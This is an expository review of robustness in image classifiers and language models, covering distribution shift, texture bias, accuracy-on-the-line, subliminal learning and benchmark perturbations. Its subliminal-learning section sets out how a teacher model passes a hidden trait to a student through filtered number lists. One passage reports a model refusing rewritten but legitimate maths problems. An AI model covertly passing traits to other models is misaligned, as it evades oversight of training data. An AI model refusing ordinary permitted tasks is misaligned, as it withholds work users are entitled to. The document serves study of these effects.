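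Relying on a superficial cue should hurt a classifier only when the cue changes between training and testing. In *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to disregard texture statistics and tested them on office objects photographed in three settings. This training raised accuracy from 11.2% to 14.7% in the setting where the test photographs had unfamiliar backgrounds. In the two settings where similar backgrounds had appeared in training, it lowered accuracy from 40.5% to 34.3% and from 40.0% to 37.8%. The pattern is the expected one, although the accuracies are low and the explanation came after the results.

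### Robustness gained in one frequency band and lost in another

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reported that a network trained and tested on only the high frequencies of ImageNet pictures reached about 50% accuracy, although people could see almost nothing in those pictures. The network may have used some of the same predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in adversarial perturbations.

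Yin and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks on images with common corruptions. One network was trained on ordinary images, one on images with random noise, and one on adversarial examples.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
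| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

Noise and many kinds of blur mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect low ones. Yin and colleagues concluded that both special kinds of training make a network rely more on low frequencies. They tested this directly by adding one wave at a time to the images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The two specially trained networks were much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest.

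The adversarially trained network's results on contrast are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they look, because it was already 9 points behind the ordinary network on uncorrupted images. Reducing contrast lowered its accuracy by 10 points and the ordinary network's by 14. Fog is a better example, since it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 15 points and the ordinary network's by only 6.

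The adversarial perturbations that fooled the ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, and Yin and colleagues expected an attacker to find errors easily in the low frequencies too. Filtering out fine detail therefore should not make a network robust. AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations, worked better against corruptions. It improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions and raised the average to 86.1%.

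### Texture, shape and newer networks

In 2018, texture was the superficial cue that drew the most attention. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

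Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on pictures with almost every distortion they tried except blurring. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones brought it to 76.7%.

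Later work questions whether the original test measured texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background alone, while leaving it on the object, raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures had. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the textures contained pieces of shape, and that people had answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

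Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Shape disrupted, 3 × 3 grid | Shape disrupted, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
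| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks depended mainly on small pieces of shape. However, their comparison is biased toward that conclusion because it removed more of the shape information than of the texture. By their own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing left about 52% of the texture. The finding that newer networks improved on older ones is more secure, because every network faced the same changes.

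Other recent studies mostly agree that newer networks use shape more. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test with separate shape-only and texture-only pictures. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large pretrained vision models, consistently favoured shape. However, the shape and texture pictures show different classes, such as clocks and strawberries, so the score compares somewhat different tasks. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent transformers tested could use shape to separate an object from its background. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet still favour texture, and that adding language to the training reduces this.

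The change has not made networks robust to attack. Of the networks in the table, CLIP matches people most closely, but the versions that Chang and colleagues fine-tuned still lost most of their accuracy under PGD. Adversarial training seems to reduce fragility without making networks use shape more. Kim and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s and found no significant change in their preference between shape and texture. Texture preference and adversarial fragility therefore seem to be largely separate problems.

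The cue a network relies on also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find prostate tumours in infrared images, which record ten wavelengths per pixel, and in ordinary stained images of the same tissue. Accuracy was lower on new patients than on training patients, by 11.2 points for infrared images and 6.2 points for stained images.

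The infrared networks relied mostly on colour, meaning the relative strength of the ten wavelengths. Removing all spatial detail by averaging lowered their score on new patients by less than half a point. Yet the infrared images contained useful spatial information. When Oh and colleagues converted them into artificial stained images, networks trained on those scored 83.2% on new patients, compared with 76.4% for networks trained on the originals.

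### One line for many models

Experiments with filters and repainted pictures show which changes can hurt a network, but not how often such changes occur in practice. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried about the mildest natural shift possible. They collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the original sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and two straight lines summarized the results (in percent):

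$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{original} - 72.7 \qquad\quad \text{ImageNet: } \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2$$

The 95% intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. A CIFAR-10 model with 95.9% original accuracy should score 89.4% on the new images, and the WideResNet-28-10 with that accuracy scored 89.7%. Slopes above 1 mean that models with higher original accuracy lost fewer points on the new images. If researchers had tuned their models too closely to the old test images, the newest and most accurate models would probably have lost the most.

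The drop seems to come from how people selected the images. Recht and colleagues asked online workers whether each candidate picture showed a given class, then used the answers to build correctly labelled test sets. Compared with the original ImageNet test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the pictures that workers chose most often and 11.8 points lower on a set that matched the selection rates of the original images.

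A straight line cannot fit the whole range, because accuracy stops at 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues got a better fit with the *probit* scale, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the conversion, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original}) + v$$

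They also showed how such a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and give each model a skill $s$. If the model labels an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Making the images harder lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount on the probit scale. If $\sigma$ is 1 and the mean difficulty rises by 0.5, accuracy falls to 90% for a model that starts at 95% and to 75% for one that starts at 85%. This relies on the same images being hard for all models.

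*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers. The table shows how well a straight line fitted the models' accuracies on the probit scale. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that a model's accuracy on familiar images exactly determined its accuracy on the new ones.

| Familiar images | Shifted images | $R^2$ |
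|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Changing the amount of training data, the training time or the model settings moved CIFAR-10 models along the line, but not off it.

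### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues' explanation for the line also helps explain why adversarial examples don't follow it. In their model, two classes form round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread by $\gamma$, and moves the averages by $\beta$ in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

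$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original})\right| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

Like random noise, a random shift is almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights and barely affects its answers. With 3,072 dimensions, $\alpha=\gamma=1$, $\beta=\sigma$ and $\delta$ of 5%, a classifier with 95% accuracy would gain or lose about half a percentage point. A shift of the same size would reduce accuracy to 74% if an adversary who knew the weights chose its direction. Natural shifts don't really have random directions, but nobody chooses them to oppose a particular network's weights.

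Random noise can break the line without any adversary. When Miller and colleagues added equal noise in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. When the noise varied in the same directions as the images themselves, it was 0.93. The Gaussian model shows why. If $w$ is a linear classifier's vector of weights, $\mu$ the average of one class, $-\mu$ that of the other and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class, then noise of size $s$ in every direction gives

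$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w + s^2\,\|w\|^2}}$$

Weights along directions in which images hardly vary add almost nothing to $w^\top\Sigma w$, so they barely affect clean accuracy. But they count fully in $\|w\|^2$. Two classifiers with $w\cdot\mu = 2$ and $w^\top\Sigma w = 1$ both have 97.7% clean accuracy. If their weight vectors have lengths 5 and 20, noise of size 0.1 reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 96% and the second's to 81%.

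According to the few-dimensions account, these same weights cause adversarial fragility. So this fragility should help predict errors when the new images contain variation that natural images lack, such as sensor noise. It should be much less predictive when the new images vary in the same ways as the old ones.

In Miller and colleagues' tests, the linear relation between accuracy on familiar and new kinds of images failed worst on medical images. Networks learned to detect tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and were then tested on images from another, where staining and imaging differed. Networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation. Training on strongly altered images reduced the spread in scores but did not remove it.

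Which of two models is more accurate can also change on new kinds of images. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one on uncorrupted images, but 25 percentage points more accurate under shot noise. Marty and colleagues' theory also predicts such reversals once a network has enough data to learn cues specific to its training environments.

### Robust networks on new photographs

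Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on their new photographs. Its result fell almost exactly on the line relating the other models' clean accuracy to their accuracy on the new images, so its robustness gave no visible benefit beyond what its clean accuracy predicted. On this line, each point of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training lowers accuracy on the new images by 1.69 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 93.7% clean accuracy, would score about 86% on the new images if it followed the line, compared with 95.5% for the best ordinary network in Recht and colleagues' study. The 86% estimate is uncertain because the robust network's synthetic training images might move it off the line.

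*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) separates two ways in which a method can help. If $\beta(\cdot)$ is the line fitted to ordinary models, the *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

*Relative robustness* is how much a method changes a model's accuracy on the new images. Suppose a method lowers a CIFAR-10 model's original accuracy from 95% to 90%, and the altered model scores 82% on Recht and colleagues' new images. The line predicts 79.4%, so the altered model's effective robustness is 2.6 points. But the unaltered model would have scored about 88% on the new images, so the relative robustness is about −6 points. Among 204 ImageNet models, few had gains in both effective and relative robustness, and none had large gains in both.

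Chang and colleagues' versions of CLIP fit this pattern, since the ones that were more robust to PGD attacks did no better on newer photographs. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) also cites earlier evidence that robustness to artificial changes does not necessarily carry over to natural shifts.

### What broader training data adds

Training on a wider range of images can move a model off the usual line relating accuracy on the old and new test sets. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 images without further training. These networks lost less accuracy between the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, so part of the usual drop seems to come from training on the original collection. They still did somewhat worse on the new images, though people do about equally well on both sets.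 Fine-tuning the networks on CIFAR-10 put them back on the line.

CLIP learned from a large collection of captioned web images, which may include some much like those in any public test set. Two CLIP models, also used without further training, were only slightly above the ordinary CIFAR-10 line and below the ImageNet networks, so CLIP's broader data gave no extra protection in this comparison. Two models on one mild shift are too little evidence to tell how much of CLIP's success elsewhere comes from having seen similar images. The direct test is to remove the training images most like the test images, retrain, and measure how much accuracy drops.

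Broader training data seems to help when it includes the kind of variation found in the new images. ImageNet pretraining changed the line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on new ones for camera-trap photographs but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new camera position but not with images all taken from above.

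Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the available corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% with ordinary training to 90.2%, probably because the training included other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog barely changed, from 90.0% to 90.6%. They also trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. Matching that one statistic was evidently not enough, since the network's accuracy on the thickest fog was 46.3%, against 74.3% for a network with ordinary training.

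### Forecasting accuracy on a new image set

Clean accuracy is the best single predictor of accuracy on new photographs of familiar classes, though it predicts how models rank better than it predicts their scores. Changing how workers selected pictures changed average ImageNet accuracy by 14 points, even though the pictures came from the same source and were correctly labelled. A forecast made without labelled examples should therefore allow for an error of at least 14 points, and it could be wrong by 45 points for a shift like the one between hospitals.

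A small labelled sample greatly reduces this uncertainty. With 500 randomly chosen images, a measured accuracy near 85% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Measuring several models on the same sample shows whether their scores follow a line. If they do, the line can be used to predict the scores of other models. Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 formula comes within 2 points of the measured score for each of the seven models they list, though those models helped to fit it. The line is less reliable for models trained in unusual ways.

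Robust accuracy is worth including in a forecast of a classifier's accuracy on new images if those images will contain noise or blur. For fog, Yin and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training would lower the forecast. For clean new photographs, robust accuracy would probably add almost nothing to a forecast based on clean accuracy, but the direct evidence for this comes from one network tested on one mild shift.

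Data coverage can matter more than either, but its effect is the hardest to estimate in advance. Training on related corruptions improved results by 36 points on impulse noise and by less than one on fog. Someone who knows what will change, such as the camera angle or the stain, can check whether the training images already vary in that respect, but they still have to measure the gain on real examples of the new images.

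## What language models add to the evidence

A pixel can become slightly brighter, but the smallest possible change to a text is one character, and a small edit can reverse the text's meaning. Deleting "not" from "do not take with alcohol" reverses the warning, while rewording the whole sentence can preserve it. The size limits that define adversarial examples for images therefore have no agreed equivalent for text.

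### What counts as a robust answer

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 2.6 million ways to replace one token in a 20-token sentence. A program could try them all, but someone would still have to decide which replacements change the correct answer. Researchers therefore usually choose a type of edit instead of a distance. If $R(x)$ is the set of allowed edits of a text $x$, and $y(x')$ is the correct answer to an edited text $x'$, the closest equivalent of robust accuracy is

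$$\Pr\big[\, f(x') = y(x') \ \text{ for every } x' \in R(x) \,\big]$$

These are the common types of edit:

| Edit | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How old is she?" becomes "What is her age?" | stays the same |
| Typing errors | "received" becomes "recieved" | stays the same |
| Names | "Maria" becomes "Aisha" | stays the same |
| Number format | "60%" becomes "60 percent" | stays the same |
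| Number values | "7 apples" becomes "9 apples" | usually changes |

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of school maths problems that differ in either names or number formats. It counts a *flip* when a model solves the original problem but not the edited one. This count needs to be compared with the number of pairs where the model solves only the edited problem. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each version would flip on 9% of pairs, even though the edit made no difference to its accuracy.

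Most such tests try one edited version of an input or a random selection of them, so they resemble tests of common corruptions in images more than tests of robust accuracy. Some tests do search for damaging text inputs, and optimized strings that look like nonsense can change a model's answers.

### Label clues and unreadable text

Text can contain predictive patterns that its writers did not intend. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a dataset for this task, researchers showed paid workers a sentence and asked them to write a second one for each of the three labels. Workers often wrote contradictions with words such as "nobody" or "never". In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict about 67% of the labels from the second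 sentence alone, about twice the rate of guessing.

A year later, Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a test for another shortcut. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first, but in half of the HANS examples it doesn't. For example, "the doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "the doctor paid the actor". Leading models of the time scored well on ordinary test sentences but got most of these cases wrong.

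Anyone can see these clues once someone points them out. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for patterns that are harder for people to read. For each ordinary passage, they found a garbled string that two small language models could translate back into the original. They then gave these strings to five other models and asked ordinary questions about them. Some questions concerned invented things, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and others were easy maths problems. As a control, the team shuffled the words of the original and inserted special characters. The average accuracies were:

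| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled string | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words | 54% | 27% |

The garbled strings were more useful than the shuffled words, even for models that were not used to make them. Something in the choice or order of tokens must have helped models from several companies.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from such strings. They took 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers and garbled only the instructions. Three models fine-tuned on this set won 49.7% of comparisons with models fine-tuned on readable instructions, where 50% means equally good. But the models also learned a lot from the answers alone, which weakens this evidence. On a separate set of questions, Llama-3-8B scored 55.7% after training with readable instructions, 54.7% with garbled ones and 51.6% with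 only the answers. The gap between garbled instructions and answers alone was wider for the larger Llama-3-70B, which scored 76.0%, 74.8% and 63.1%.

Duan and colleagues connect their garbled strings with the fragile image features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, but the two are only partly alike. In the relabelled images, the visible content contradicted the label. The garbled strings still contain many words from the original, and models rely mainly on those words. The strings worked much less well when the team kept the original words out. A closer equivalent would be a string whose readable words point to one answer while its other tokens point to another. It would also help to know how many of the questions people can answer from the strings.

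### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training text has no visible connection with what the model learns from it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Tell a language model, the *teacher*, that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
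3. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a *student*, usually a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on the remaining replies.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat" more frequently than it did before training. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, and a simple calculation suggests why. Let $d$ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let $J$ be the matrix that records how the model's output for some input responds to each weight. The two outputs then differ by about $Jd$. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, with squared error and step size $\eta$, its weights change by

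$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J\, d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot d = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Whether the pattern belongs to the data or the model

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) contrast two explanations for how a model's preference could affect the numbers it writes. A model told to love cats might write more nines because it learned from natural text that people say cats have nine lives. Or accidental connections among its weights might link cats to particular numbers. To distinguish these explanations, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student, reasoning that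 noise should obscure learned associations but add accidental ones. The preference passed from teacher to student became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B.

This favours the accidental explanation, although noise might also make a model easier to change with any kind of training. Training the noisy models on text that openly praises cats would test this.

The effect can also depend on details unrelated to the numbers. Nief and colleagues raised the rate at which a Qwen model named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when they tested it with the same standing instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% without them. They attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect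 in a small model after training all its weights, so LoRA isn't necessary.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights, which complicates the accidental explanation. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models, and trained control students on numbers from teachers without the animal preference. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students.

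| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
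| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The small effects are unlikely to be due to chance. In the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would produce more than 586 only one time in twenty. But typical transfer between different models is weaker than the medians, which leave out the students that did not beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that made the students somewhat worse at predicting text.

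Part of the signal is in how often each number comes first in the teacher's replies. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies, then built new lists by drawing every number independently from them. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

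Two other findings are evidence against purely random connections. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits transfer in clusters, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's account implies that teachers with similar preferences, such as for lions and tigers, need not produce similar numbers. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with copies of Pythia saved at different stages of its original training. Teachers made from early copies strongly preferred the chosen animal but passed on little of that preference to students with the same starting weights. Transfer rose sharply only in later copies, so it depends not only on shared weights but also on something the model acquires while learning from natural text.

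The number lists contain the signal, but what it means depends largely on the model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier evidence that most of the effect comes from a few "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Finding these tokens requires the teachers as well as the text. By contrast, networks trained on the relabelled images could classify natural photographs, which shows that the patterns in those images predict something outside the networks. Nobody has shown that the numbers a cat-loving model writes predict anything about cats in human writing. Comparing the teacher's number frequencies with those in documents about cats would test this directly.

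Richer text contains more signals that different models can recognize. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer can occur between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. This is less surprising, since ordinary sentences can hint at a preference in ways any model trained on human language could pick up.

### Common answers and common tasks

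Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of existing text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from this that models would make more errors when the correct answer is unusual text, even on tasks with only one correct answer. They also expected more errors on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones.

Suppose a model is decoding a message in which each letter stands for another. Its reading of the letters is slightly uncertain, and favours the correct sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text, a model that combines both kinds of evidence will rate it five times as likely as the correct one. In one test, the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

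Their results for GPT-4 matched the predictions:

| Task | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | likely answer, 51% | unlikely answer, 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | likely answer, 97% | unlikely answer, 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | common version, 42% | rare version, 23% |

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems before answering. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller. The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first, for example. The effect returned on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words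 that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

Tests of models from 2026 show how much the result can depend on the tools available. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems in obscure languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models could all solve these problems in Python, but the highest score in any of the obscure languages was 11.2%, even when models could see the output of their code and try again.

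Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the designers of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Rarity also doesn't predict which languages are hardest. GitHub lists 2,028 projects for Brainfuck and only 86 for Befunge-98, yet the best score was lower in Brainfuck (6.2%) than in Befunge-98 (11.2%).

The gap nearly vanished for one model when it could work as a coding agent. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six agents on the same problems in four of the five languages. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) gives average scores of 99.7% for GPT-5.4, 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.3% for Kimi K2.5. According to *Frontier Agents and Metaprogramming* (2026), the strongest agents replaced the rare task with a common one by writing Python programs that generated the unfamiliar code.

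### Familiar problems in altered form

Changing the details of a familiar problem should help show whether a model has learned a method or memorized the problem. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) changes the numbers in word problems and recomputes the answers. The best-known test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, uses 50 versions of each of 100 school maths problems, with new names and numbers. The paper introducing it reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions, and presented this as evidence that the models could not really reason.

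Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models. They allowed for the fact that the 5,000 new versions come from only 100 problems, and so provide much less independent evidence than 5,000 separate problems would. They found a statistically significant change in only 8 models, and larger numbers in the new versions accounted for half of those 8 cases. So for most of these models, the test does not show that they had memorized the original problems.

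In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on harsher changes. They rewrote competition maths problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag. The mathematics stayed the same, and for nearly every change the prompt included instructions for undoing it. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two smaller open models. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer, so mathematical ability alone would not have predicted that drop.

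Even a strong model can be sensitive to one format. On one year's problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across a grid and 65% when it ran up and down. Both layouts contain the same text, but the vertical one breaks up words, which changes how the model divides the input into tokens.

In a test of 30 logic problems in *INDUCTION* (2026), renaming every symbol changed the number solved from 20 to 22 for GPT-5.2 and from 12 to 10 for Gemini 3, differences too small to separate from chance. Unusual premises may be harder than unusual names. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models to work out the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. These tasks are long and open-ended, so the errors may not come from the unfamiliar premises.

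### Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar text

The frequency of a task and the likelihood of its correct answer help predict where a language model will make errors, but not how many. Both effects depend on the model, the difficulty of the task and the available tools. Companies rarely publish their full training text, so researchers must estimate frequency from substitutes such as web text or GitHub counts. The Brainfuck and Befunge-98 scores show how misleading these substitutes can be.

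Testing the same problems in familiar and unfamiliar forms gives a more direct estimate. Suppose changing the form turns 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. With 677 independent pairs, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is about 2.4 percentage points. With 30 pairs it is about 11 points, so the test could miss a serious weakness. Testers also have to give the model the tools it will have in use, and they should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

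Some of the mathematics for images doesn't apply directly to typed text. Someone typing can choose only from a fixed set of token embeddings, so they can't move an input a short distance along an unused direction, as Melamed and colleagues' theorem requires. The volume arguments don't apply directly either, because they concern small changes in a continuous space. Both might still apply to an attacker who can alter the embedding vectors themselves.

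The linear relationship between accuracy on old and new photographs may not hold for language models either. It comes mostly from comparing models doing the same task on similar images. Unfamiliar text often changes the task, and a model may respond by refusing, spending longer on the problem or writing a program. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* notes that the six coding agents' scores differ far more on the obscure languages than on any mainstream benchmark, so their ordinary coding scores would not have predicted those gaps well.
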